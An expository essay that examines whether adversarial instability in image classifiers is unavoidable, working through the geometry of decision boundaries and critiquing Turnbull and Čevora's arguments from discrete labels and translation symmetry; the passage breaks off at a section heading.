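# Is adversarial instability in image classifiers unavoidable? The arguments from translation symmetry and discrete labels

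## What adversarial instability is, and four meanings of "unavoidable"

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "peacock" or "toaster". Adversarial instability means that a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can switch the label even though the picture still shows the same thing. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a typical example in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. An 18-layer network correctly labelled a photograph "peacock", but answered "scorpion" after they made changes too small to see.

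Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the search for one an attack. Defences have made attacks harder but haven't stopped them, and some researchers suspect that no defence ever will. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, argued that the task of classifying images itself causes the instability, which therefore affects any program that does it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "unavoidable" means, and defining it precisely takes a little geometry.

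### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32-by-32 picture, the size used in the CIFAR-10 collection, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A 224-by-224 picture, a common size for networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, has 150,528. Each picture is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and all the possible pictures of one size form a cube. Most of them look like static. Setting every value at random amounts to picking a random point in the cube, as Dai and Gifford (2021) point out in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*.

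A classifier gives each point in the cube one label, which divides the cube into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. The output is a hard label, meaning one item from a finite list. Most networks first compute a score for every label, and these scores vary smoothly, but the last step outputs only the label with the highest score.

The size of a change to a picture (the perturbation size) depends on how one measures it. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of values that changed. An L∞ limit lets an attacker change the whole picture slightly, while an L0 limit allows large changes to a few values. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) gives a small L∞ limit as a standard choice for images. RobustBench, a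 public ranking of hardened classifiers that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes, also mostly uses L∞, with limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. (Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, so these limits are eight steps and four.) None of these measures captures human perception well, and size is only a stand-in for "too small to notice", which nobody has defined exactly.

The robust radius of a picture is the distance from it to the nearest picture with a different label. For a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values and checks the sign of the total, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it exactly:

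$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^{\top}x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The numerator is the absolute value of the score. The denominator is the size of the weights *w* in the norm *q*, the dual of the norm *p* used to measure the perturbation. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, and the dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

One simple classifier only compares brightness. It adds up the values in the left half of the picture, subtracts those in the right half, and answers "left" if the result is zero or more and "right" otherwise. For a 32-by-32 grey picture, stored as 3,072 values, with every value at 0.51 on the left and 0.49 on the right, the score is 1,536 × 0.02 = 30.72. All the weights are +1 or −1, so the L∞ radius is 30.72 / 3,072 = 0.01 and the L2 radius is 30.72 / √3,072, about 0.55. The formula does not cover L0, but changing one value can lower the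 score by at most 0.51, so flipping the label takes 61 changes. The right-hand column gives the results for the same picture at 224 by 224.

| Measure | Robust radius at 32×32 | Robust radius at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L2 | 0.55 | 3.88 |
| L0 | 61 values (2%) | 2,952 values (2%) |

A change of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps, well under the eight that RobustBench allows for small pictures. The L2 radius is seven times larger on the finer grid, although the picture looks the same, so an L2 figure means little without the image size.

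The attack works mainly because the attacker chooses the direction of the change. Changing every value in the small picture by 0.01, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about 0.55, far less than the 30.72 that a flip requires. Bastounis and colleagues report the same pattern in real networks, which random noise typically affects far less than a calculated change does. Testing a classifier with random noise can therefore miss the weakness entirely.

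The brightness classifier also makes no mistake when its label flips. Once the picture is pushed past the boundary, the right half really is brighter, so "right" is the correct answer. A flipped label is a fault only if the picture still shows the same thing, and definitions in the literature handle this differently. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) list three in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. One compares the new label with the label the classifier gave before. Another compares it with the true label of the original picture. A stricter one compares it with the true label of the altered picture, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under that definition. The three nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and changes that don't alter the true label. They differ at the borderline between classes, and some of the proofs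 rely on cases there.

The margin is the gap between two classes that a classifier keeps apart. If every picture in one class lies at least 1 unit from every picture in the other, a boundary halfway between them guarantees each picture a robust radius of 0.5, and no boundary can guarantee both classes more. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) requires an attack, by definition, to be smaller than half the distance between classes. *RAT* (2025), however, uses "input-space margin" as another name for the robust radius.

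### Shifted pictures

Translation invariance, or shift invariance, means that the right label stays the same when the content of a picture moves sideways, up or down. A cat moved ten pixels to the left is still a cat. This is a property of the task, and experiments can determine whether a given network also keeps its label under shifts.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) defines invariance as f(g(A)) = f(A), meaning that the output f does not change when the image A is shifted by g. It contrasts this with equivariance, f(g(A)) = g(f(A)), where the output shifts along with the image. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the whole image, which gives only equivariance, though people often describe these networks as invariant. Many of them also have pooling layers that summarise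 small fixed windows, whose contents change when the image shifts by one pixel, and final layers that tie each feature to a fixed position.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures by moving the crop one pixel in the most damaging direction. The label changed for about 14% of pictures with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and for about 7% with DINOv2, a much larger model trained on unlabelled images. The network in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), which is designed to resist shifts, gives consistent answers about 99% of the time, even when the shift is a fraction of a pixel, provided the shifts are cyclic, meaning that whatever leaves one side of the image comes back on the other. When a camera turns slightly, new scenery enters the frame, and Shifman and Weiss found that networks with a guarantee for cyclic shifts still changed some answers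 in that case.

A shift that doesn't change what an image shows can still be a very large change by the measures above. If a 32-by-32 image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three color values, so 96 values change by the full amount of 1. The L∞ size of this change is 1, about thirty times the RobustBench limit, and its L2 size is 9.8. So the fact that a shifted cat is still a cat does not by itself imply anything about tiny perturbations.

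### The thesis of 2023

Turnbull and Čevora, of the company Artefact in London, make such an argument as part of a wider case. They class adversarial examples with the camouflage of chameleons and octopuses, as something any perceptual system is vulnerable to once it has to sort the world into fixed categories. They name three causes.

The first cause they give is the symmetry of the task. Every picture has many shifted copies that must share its label, which they think creates more places where another class can come close. The second is discrete labels, because a continuous space of pictures cannot map onto a list of separate labels without a boundary somewhere. The third is that classifiers treat a picture as if it were the object it shows. A photograph loses the object's true size, its surroundings and whatever is hidden behind something else, so things that are very different in life,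 such as wings and ears, can look alike in a picture. The picture may also be a photograph of a photograph, which no classifier can rule out from the pixels alone.

They say incomplete labelling worsens the problem. If a training picture shows both a cat and a dog but is labelled only "cat", the classifier learns to treat the dog as either evidence for "cat" or noise.

Turnbull and Čevora propose four remedies, which they acknowledge are partial: raising image resolution, supplying context, labeling everything in the training pictures, and limiting attackers' access to the system, for instance by capping queries. Limiting access leaves the classifier as unstable as before. It bears on whether an attacker can compute the harmful change in practice, which Bastounis and colleagues treat as a separate question from whether such a change exists. None of the four remedies removes hard labels, though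 Turnbull and Čevora also suggest having the classifier output probability distributions.

Despite its firm title, the paper also calls instability "in some sense a non-fundamental issue", because by its calculation the share of image space affected shrinks towards zero as resolution rises. This fits the title only if "necessary" means something weak. The paper's distinction between formal and computational instability helps show how weak. A classifier is formally unstable if, for any distance ε above zero, however small, there are two pictures within ε of each other that get different labels. It is computationally unstable if this holds for every ε down to a minimum resolution, below which differences do not count.

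The floor makes less difference than it might seem to. If differently labelled pairs exist at every distance, they also exist within any larger distance, so formal instability implies computational instability. The practical importance would depend on how many pictures are affected, as Turnbull and Čevora more or less concede when they write that neither kind need be a problem if the unstable region is small. They would like a picture "picked at random" to be unlikely to fall in that region, but how likely that is depends on what the picture is picked from, since a random point of the cube looks like static rather than a photograph.

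### Four claims

"Instability is unavoidable" can therefore mean at least four things:

1. Some unstable point exists, whatever the classifier.
2. Most points of image space are unstable, whatever the classifier.
3. Most natural images (photographs and the like) are unstable under changes people cannot see, whatever the classifier.
4. Every network trained so far is unstable.

The verdict can differ for each.

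Claim 1 holds if just one pair of neighbouring pictures has different labels. The brightness classifier has many such pairs, and they don't make it a worse classifier. Formal instability establishes nothing stronger than Claim 1.

Claim 2 is about volume. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises several supporting theorems, which show that when a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few sizeable pieces, most points have a neighbour in a different piece. Dai and Gifford proved a version for digital images that holds for every classifier, except possibly for one very large class. Their result also applies to a person labelling images on a monitor by eye, so claim 2 can be true of a classifier that nobody would consider faulty.

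Natural images fill almost none of that volume. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in roughly 20 independent ways, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A theorem about most points of the cube can hold even if every photograph is far from a boundary, so claim 2 does not imply claim 3. Some theorems use the distribution of the data, but they assume that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked three image collections, found that the classes occupy far smaller volumes than this assumption requires, and judged the theory inconclusive for such data.

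Claim 4 is about history, and measurements bear on it directly. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures a network still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Networks trained to resist attack do much better, and one in the same study reaches 71.07%. On ImageNet at 4/255, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a network trained to resist attack that falls from 75.0% to 53.6%, so the attack overturned more than a quarter of its correct answers. These robust accuracies may be too high, since a better attack could lower them. Bastounis and colleagues write that experiments suggest the vulnerability is present in all convolutional networks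 and "applies to almost any image". The remark about images fits ordinary networks but overstates the case for those trained to resist attack.

Claim 4 does not imply claim 3, because there might be a stable classifier that nobody has trained yet. For example, the same survey describes a result in which, for certain specially built data, every accurate network of a given size is open to attack, but a larger network is both accurate and stable.

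## Why discrete labels force a boundary, and how thin it can be

Turnbull and Čevora name three causes of adversarial instability, and the argument from discrete labels comes closest to a proof. It correctly shows that discrete labels force a boundary, but this establishes only claim 1, that some unstable point exists.

### The proof

A classifier is stable at a picture if all pictures within some distance of it get the same label. This distance must be above zero, but it can be tiny and can differ from picture to picture. For hard labels, stability is the same as continuity.

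Suppose a classifier is stable at every picture in the cube. Let A be the set of pictures it labels "cat" and B the set of all the others. Each picture in A has a small ball around it that stays inside A, and the same holds for B. Sets with this property are called open. A space is connected if it can't be divided into two non-empty open sets that don't overlap. A and B don't overlap, and together they fill the cube. So if the cube is connected, one of them is empty, and the classifier labels either every picture "cat" or none of them. The same argument applies to every other label, so the classifier gives all pictures the same label. This is a case of the standard result that a continuous map from a connected space to a discrete set is constant.

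To see that the cube is connected, suppose A and B each contained a picture. The straight line between the two pictures lies in the cube, because every point on it is a blend of them. Its midpoint is in A or in B, so one half of the line still has one end in A and the other in B. If we keep halving the line this way, the two ends converge to a single picture, which must also be in A or in B. If it is in A, so is a small ball around it. But after enough halvings both ends lie inside that ball, and one of them is in B, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if the picture is in B.

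A classifier that uses two labels is therefore unstable for at least one picture, meaning that pictures with a different label lie arbitrarily close to it. Turnbull and Čevora overstate this in their appendix when they write that such points change label under "any" perturbation. If a classifier labels numbers "high" from 0.5 upwards, 0.5 changes label when it decreases but not when it increases.

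The appendix proof correctly relies on connectedness, but the main text states the result for any compact space. In ordinary geometry, a compact space is closed and bounded, meaning it includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. Compactness doesn't guarantee the result. For example, the numbers from 0 to 0.4 together with those from 0.6 to 1 form a compact set, but a classifier that labels the lower interval "low" and the upper one "high" is stable at every point. Compactness isn't necessary either, since the proof works on the whole number line, which is unbounded.

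The cube is both compact and connected, so the slip doesn't affect the conclusion about it. The slip matters more for photographs, which need not form a connected set. If photographs of cats and photographs of dogs form separate pieces, like the two stretches of numbers, a classifier can be stable on all of them.

### Digital pictures

The proof does not apply to the pictures that computers store. With 256 levels for each value, there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible 32-by-32 colour pictures, a finite number with about 7,400 digits. Any two different pictures differ by at least one level, or 1/255, in at least one value. No picture has a neighbour closer than that, so every classifier of digital pictures is stable by the definition above, even one that assigns labels at random.

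The argument also works without topology. One digital picture can be turned into another by changing one value by one level at a time, which takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. If the two pictures have different labels, at least one step must change the label. The pictures before and after that step differ by a single brightness level in one colour of one pixel. This change has an L0 size of 1 and L∞ and L2 sizes of about 0.004, and nobody could see it. Every classifier that uses two labels therefore gives different labels to some pair of pictures that look identical. The same is true of a person who always gives the same answer to the same picture.

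Such a pair is also easy to find. Anyone who can query the classifier can check the middle of the walk, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat, which takes at most 20 queries. But the pair is of little use to an attacker, who wants a picture that plainly shows a cat and gets the label "dog". If the walk changes the picture from top to bottom, most of the pictures along the way show the upper part of a dog above the lower part of a cat, and the label may well switch at one of these composites. The argument doesn't show that the label switches near a picture that plainly shows a cat.

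### How little a boundary proves

Suppose the classifier that labels numbers "high" from 0.5 upwards receives only inputs between 0 and 1. A change of size ε can flip the label only for borderline inputs, those within ε of 0.5. These fill a stretch of length 2ε, so if the inputs are spread evenly, they make up a share 2ε of the total. That is 0.8% of the inputs when ε is one brightness level and 6.3% when it is eight.

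Suppose the inputs come only from two clusters, one between 0 and 0.3 and the other between 0.7 and 1. The boundary is still there, as the proof requires, but it lies in the gap between the clusters. Every input that occurs has a robust radius of at least 0.2.

The same can happen with images. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) created two classes of 100-by-100 pictures. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted pixel values, on 5,000 pictures of each class, and it classified new pictures without error. Its weights were near zero for pixels in the left half and roughly equal for those in the right half.

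Reaching the boundary from either class requires turning the right half grey, and a person would also place that picture between the two classes. An idealised classifier that averages the right half and compares the result with 0.5 has an L∞ robust radius of 0.5, or about 127 brightness levels, when that half is fully black or white. The L2 radius is 0.5 × √5,000, or about 35.

This toy problem is "very artificial", as Tanay and Griffin say, but it is an image classification task with hard labels and 10,000 dimensions, and none of its pictures is unstable in any sense that matters. So hard labels alone can't be the reason photographs are unstable.

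Turnbull and Čevora nearly agree. They concede that a small unstable region need not matter, and they write that adversarial examples don't imply instability "in the colloquial sense". They think the practical problem is badly calibrated probabilities near the boundary, a problem with soft outputs rather than hard labels.

### Thick boundaries

Discrete labels would be a much more serious problem if the boundary filled whole regions instead of forming a thin surface. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested something similar. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", which means that every ball, however small, contains an adversarial example.

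Tanay and Griffin described a classifier that behaves this way. It labels a positive number "+" if the number is irrational and "−" if it is rational, and does the reverse for negative numbers. A real number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier practically always gets the sign right. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, which the classifier mislabels, so the decision boundary is the entire number line.

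Tanay and Griffin point out that it's hard to see why a trained network would end up with a rule like that. A computer couldn't run it anyway. Computers store ordinary decimal values as fractions, so a program following this rule would misclassify every positive and negative number, and its answers would be perfectly stable away from zero.

Turnbull and Čevora nevertheless believe they have found dense labels in a very simple filter. They call two features entangled when the region where one is strongest is close to the region where the other is strongest. In the extreme case, the two regions are dense in each other. To demonstrate this, they compare each point (x, y) of the unit square with four filters (p, 1 − p), where p is 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and colour the point according to the filter that matches it best. They report a speckled area that they describe as "not just a computational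 instability but a true unstable region".

The paper's text defines the "best" filter as the one with the largest dot product, but the caption defines it as the one at the smallest L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates). A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that neither rule produces dense colours.

The coordinates of each filter add up to 1, so all four lie on one line. The L1 distance from a point to a filter is

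$$|x-p| + |y-(1-p)| \;=\; |p-x| + |p-(1-y)|$$

The right-hand side is the distance on the number line from p to x, plus the distance from p to 1 − y. For any p between x and 1 − y, these two distances add up to the gap between x and 1 − y, so all the filters in that range tie exactly. At the point (0.9, 0.9), the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and contains all four filters, so each filter's distance is 0.8.

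Four-way ties fill the corner where x is at least 2/3 and y is at least 3/4, and the opposite corner, where x is at most 1/4 and y is at most 1/3. Each corner has an area of 1/12, so together they cover a sixth of the square. Including two-way and three-way ties for first place raises the share to 19/36, or 53%.

When filters tie, the program has to pick one. If it always picked the first filter on its list, a region of four-way ties would be one solid colour. But a computer can't store 1/3 and 2/3 exactly. In standard double precision, the two stored values add up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ less than 1, and the subtractions can introduce further errors of about that size, depending on the last digits of x and y. These errors can break the tie one way at one point and another way at the next, so rounding error probably causes the speckle.

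The ties happen only because of the particular filters chosen. Any two of the four filters differ by the same amount in both coordinates. For example, (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/3) differ by 1/6 in each coordinate. If one filter moves slightly off the line, its ties with the others shrink to thin lines.

Rounding affects real systems. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* lists how graphics chips handle floating-point numbers among the ordinary differences between devices, and attributes most instability in many applications to such differences rather than to attackers. But rounding errors alone are tiny, and they can normally change a label only where the two highest scores are already almost equal.

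Dot products, which networks do use, divide the square even more simply. The score of a filter (p, 1 − p) is px + (1 − p)y, which equals y + p(x − y). Where x is larger than y, the filter with the largest p wins, which is (2/3, 1/3). Where x is smaller, the filter with the smallest p wins, which is (1/4, 3/4). The other two filters never win outright, so the square splits into two triangles separated by the diagonal x = y.

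Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, can't turn a small change into a jump. If no value in a window changes by more than 0.01, the largest value can't change by more than 0.01 either. Turnbull and Čevora suspect that max-pooling brings the same trouble into most convolutional networks because it isn't differentiable, but that only means its slope can change abruptly. The same limit holds for ReLU, a standard building block of networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the magnification comes from the weights. Szegedy and colleagues used this property of max-pooling and ReLU when they worked out limits on how much each layer can magnify a change.

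Turnbull and Čevora expect a similar effect from softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities. But softmax never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't move the boundary.

### Why network boundaries are thin

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we fix which units do which, the whole network reduces to one affine formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many such formulas. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a division of the input space into finitely many convex regions, with a single affine function in each. Its method covers convolutions, pooling, batch normalisation in a trained network, and residual connections (shortcuts that skip layers). Max-pooling can be included because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and *The Geometric Structure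 of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) also notes that ReLU networks can represent the maximum.

The boundary between two labels is where the difference between their scores is zero. Inside each region, this difference is an affine function. Any zeros form a flat piece with one dimension fewer than the space, like a sheet of paper in a room, unless the difference is zero throughout the region. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) proved a precise version of this in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* for fully connected ReLU networks whose single output is compared with a threshold. For all but finitely many thresholds, the boundary either misses a region or cuts through it in a flat piece.

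The exceptional thresholds occur where the output is constant over a region. For instance, the score ReLU(x − 0.6) − ReLU(0.4 − x) is exactly zero for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0, the boundary is that whole interval, a fifth of the range from 0 to 1, but with a threshold of 0.01 it is the single point 0.61. A trained network's boundary would be thick only if one of its constant outputs exactly equaled the threshold.

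Barring exact ties, then, the boundary of a ReLU network has no volume. It consists of finitely many flat pieces, so any point off these pieces has a ball around it with a single label. This rules out dense labels, which zero volume alone would not do, since the fractions are dense on the number line but take up no length.

Many newer networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they have no flat pieces to count. The usual ones are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near each point. The zeros of an analytic function on the cube have no volume either, unless the function is zero everywhere.

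The number of regions is finite, but it can grow exponentially with the number of layers, as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts from earlier work. The boundary can bend wherever it passes from one region to the next. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) raises the possibility that some regions are too small to contain a single item of digital data.

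*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) counts the pieces of the decision boundary for a toy task with two-dimensional inputs and 300 training points in each class. Ordinary training gave a boundary of 491 pieces and a test accuracy of 99.65%. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked examples, gave 254 pieces and 100%. In the paper's experiments, fewer pieces were associated with greater robustness. These numbers don't carry over to photographs, but the boundary was thin in both cases.

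Measurements on trained networks also suggest that errors fill solid regions rather than tiny isolated spots. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved an image of a handwritten 4 step by step along the direction of an attack. The network's scores changed in nearly straight segments, and it kept assigning wrong labels over a wide stretch of the line.

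They also argued that errors at isolated points couldn't explain why different networks make the same mistakes. They built adversarial examples for a deep network and showed them to a much simpler classifier. When both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that Gu and Rigazio likewise found the pockets of adversarial examples to be relatively large and continuous, which makes them easier for an attacker to hit than isolated points would be.

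A thin boundary can also lie very close to the data, which is how Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples. Suppose all cat pictures sit at 0 on a line and all dog pictures at 1, and there is a second direction in which the training pictures don't vary. A straight boundary that crosses the line at 0.5 at a right angle gives both classes a robust radius of 0.5. Tilting the boundary around the crossing point until it makes an angle of one degree with the line keeps every picture correctly labeled, but reduces the robust radius to 0.5 × sin 1°, or about 0.009.

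Tanay and Griffin showed that tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make the classifier arbitrarily vulnerable to adversarial changes without reducing its accuracy. The tilt doesn't make the labels more discrete or the boundary thinner. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that every possible boundary in a space of thousands of dimensions must come close to most points, in the sense that changing a few values is enough to cross it. Whether every boundary must come close to most points depends on the geometry of the space and on where the pictures lie in it.

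## The argument from translation symmetry, step by step

The first cause of instability that Turnbull and Čevora give is the symmetry of the task. They use it to try to show geometrically that other classes must come close. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists their paper only as a preprint, and there appears to be no published reply to it or later work that uses the argument.

### From shifts to copies

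The argument starts with changes to a picture that don't change its label, such as moving a cat sideways. These changes form a group, which means that doing one after another amounts to another such change, each can be undone by another, and doing nothing counts as one. Applying every change in the group to a single picture produces a set of pictures called its orbit.

The ball of radius ε around the picture contains everything within an L2 distance of ε. Each change in the group moves this ball to one of the picture's copies. A picture of another class may be far from the original but close to one of these copies. Since the copies must share the original's label, the boundary then has to pass through the small gap between that copy and the other picture. A finer grid has more positions, so there are more copies that a picture of another class could be close to.

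Shifts form a group only if they are cyclic, because an ordinary shift pushes part of the picture out of the frame and no later shift brings it back. Rotations and reflections can also change the correct label, since two quarter-turns make a 6 into a 9 and a reflection makes a "b" into a "d". Both problems can be fixed with small changes to the argument.

The paper also overestimates the number of copies as about the square of the number of pixels. A 32-by-32 grid has 32 × 32 = 1,024 cyclic shifts, one per pixel. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, likewise count *d* shifts for a signal of *d* values. Combining each shift with any of four rotations, with or without a reflection, gives 8,192 transformations, which is eight times the number of pixels. The square of the number of pixels is over a million.

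### How much nearer is "nearer"?

The orbit includes the original picture, so another picture is never farther from the nearest copy than from the original. This alone doesn't determine how much closer the nearest copy is.

The difference can be large. Suppose one class consists of black pictures with a white 3-by-3 square, and the other of the same pictures with one corner of the square missing. In 32-by-32 colour pictures, one with a whole square on the left and one with a damaged square on the right differ in 17 pixels, or 51 values, so the distance between the pictures is √51 ≈ 7.1. Shifting the whole square to the damaged one's position leaves only one pixel different, which reduces the distance to √3 ≈ 1.7.

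It can also be nothing at all. Every shifted copy of a plain grey picture is the same picture.

For two pictures of random static, the difference is small. At 32 by 32, they are typically about 22.6 apart, and a rough calculation that treats the 8,192 copies as independent puts the nearest copy about 21.8 away, or 3.5% closer. At 224 by 224, there are 401,408 copies, but the nearest is about 157.4 away compared with a typical distance of about 158.4, or only 0.6% closer. So for random pictures, the extra copies on a finer grid don't offset the effect of the extra dimensions.

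A more basic problem with this step is that the copying only revealed a close pair that already existed. In the example of the squares, a damaged square on the left belonged to its class before the copying, and it was 1.7 from the whole square on the left.

This holds for any classifier that keeps its label under the whole group. If a picture with a different label lies at distance *r* from one of the copies, we can apply the inverse transformation to both, which turns the copy back into the original. Cyclic shifts, mirrors and quarter-turns only rearrange the values in a picture, so the two pictures are still *r* apart, and by assumption neither label has changed. The original therefore also has a differently labelled picture at distance *r*. So all the copies have the same robust radius as the original, whether we measure it in L0, L2 or L∞, and having more of them doesn't bring the boundary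 any closer.

Symmetry can limit the choice of classifier. A classifier that may treat the left and right of a picture differently can sometimes separate two training pictures by a wider margin than one that must treat both sides alike, and Singla and colleagues worked out this loss of margin for linear classifiers. The claim concerns particular classifiers and data, and it needs a separate argument.

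The copied balls can also enlarge the region where a classifier is guaranteed to be robust. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) starts with a ball around an input in which the label is guaranteed to stay the same. If the classifier is invariant, the guarantee extends to every transformed copy of the ball, because any input that a permitted transformation can carry into the ball must have the same label. The paper mainly considers sets of points in space, such as laser scans, rather than photographs. For those, translation invariance means that an attacker gains nothing by moving all the points the same way, and only the rest of the change counts against the guaranteed radius. But the theorem holds for any invariant classifier and any group of transformations. It uses the same set as Turnbull and Čevora do, a ball and all its copies, but reaches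 the opposite conclusion.

### The volume bound

Turnbull and Čevora next ask how much of image space the balls can fill. In *k* dimensions, if |*G*| is the number of changes in the group, the ball and its copies together have a volume of at most

$$|G| \times \frac{\pi^{k/2}}{\Gamma(k/2+1)} \times \varepsilon^{k}$$

The middle factor is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, so for even *k* the denominator is the factorial of *k*/2. Adding up the volumes counts any overlap between balls more than once and includes any parts outside the cube, so the true figure can't be higher.

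The bound tends to zero as *k* grows, because the factorial eventually outgrows the other terms. For *k* = 3,072 and ε = 1, one ball has a volume of about 10^−3466, in a cube of volume 1. All 8,192 copies bring the total to about 10^−3462. The paper's larger count gives about 10^−3460, so the overcount doesn't change the limit.

The same visible change has a larger L2 size on a finer grid, so a fixed ε allows less visible change as pictures get larger. Letting ε grow in proportion to √*k* corrects for this. The bound still tends to zero as long as the typical change per value stays below about 0.242, or 62 brightness levels, which is far more than the change made by any attack that is hard to see.

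So the mathematics of the limit is sound. Turnbull and Čevora conclude from it that the instability due to symmetry fades as resolution rises. This conclusion is weaker than the claim in their title, and it explains their first remedy.

### One ball and a whole boundary

Even this weaker conclusion doesn't follow. The bound concerns the balls around one picture and its copies, but a classifier is unstable at any point near its decision boundary, a surface that runs through the whole cube.

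Suppose a classifier answers "bright" if the average of a picture's values is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. It has every symmetry the argument requires, because rearranging a picture doesn't change its average. The average of *k* random values has a standard deviation of 0.289/√*k*, and changing the average by *t* takes an L2 change of *t*√*k*, spread evenly over the values. The two factors of √*k* cancel, so the distance to the boundary (counted as negative on the dark side) has a standard deviation of 0.289 at any resolution. A distance of 1 is about 3.5 standard deviations, so over 99.9% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 from the boundary.

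| Picture | One ball of radius 1 | Ball and all its copies | Share of cube within 1 of the boundary | Typical distance between random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grey | 10^−40 | 10^−37 | 99.9% | 4.1 |
| 32×32 colour | 10^−3466 | 10^−3462 | 99.9% | 22.6 |
| 224×224 colour | 10^−296,930 | 10^−296,924 | 99.9% | 158.4 |

The volume of the balls shrinks drastically, while the share of the cube near the boundary stays the same. The boundary even gets closer relative to the distance between two random pictures.

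These results are consistent because the region within 1 of the boundary is a union of infinitely many balls of radius 1, one around each boundary point. For 32 by 32 images, covering that region with a finite number of such balls would take more than 10^3465 of them, and an orbit has only 8,192.

The argument depends on the volume of the thin layer of points within a distance ε of the decision boundary. The mathematician Hermann Weyl published a formula for the volume of such layers around surfaces in 1939, and Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) apply it to neural networks in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*. For a small enough ε, the layer's volume is about 2ε times the area of the boundary. They estimate this volume by attacking random points and counting how often the attack succeeds within ε. This tends to underestimate the volume, because an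 attack can miss a nearby boundary.

For the brightness classifier the area is known. Its boundary is the cut through the centre of the cube at right angles to the main diagonal, and Bartha, Fodor and Gonzalez Merino (2020), in *Central diagonal sections of the n-cube*, proved that from three dimensions on, its area keeps rising with the dimension, towards √(6/π) ≈ 1.38. So the boundary does not shrink as pictures get finer. For ε = 0.01 the layer fills about 2 × 0.01 × 1.38, or 2.8% of the cube. (For ε = 1 the same sum would give 276%, so that case needs the calculation with standard deviations.)

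None of this depends on symmetry. The earlier classifier that compares the left half of a picture with the right is not shift-invariant, since moving a picture by half its width usually reverses the answer. Yet the distances from random pictures to its boundary have exactly the same distribution as for the shift-invariant classifier, because replacing every value in the right half by 1 minus that value turns one classifier into the other without changing any distance.

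In L∞, the brightness classifier's answer on random pictures becomes easier to flip as resolution increases. At 32 by 32, changing every value by one brightness level can flip the answer for about 55% of them, and changing every value by four levels can flip it for 99.7%. At 224 by 224, one level is enough for practically all of them.

These figures are for random static, so they bear on claim 2, which is about most of image space. By contrast, a 32-by-32 photograph with an average brightness of 0.3 is at least 11 units from the same boundary. Measurements are needed to find out how resolution affects trained networks on real photographs, because the volume bound can't show whether it helps or hurts.

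### Small volumes and small risks

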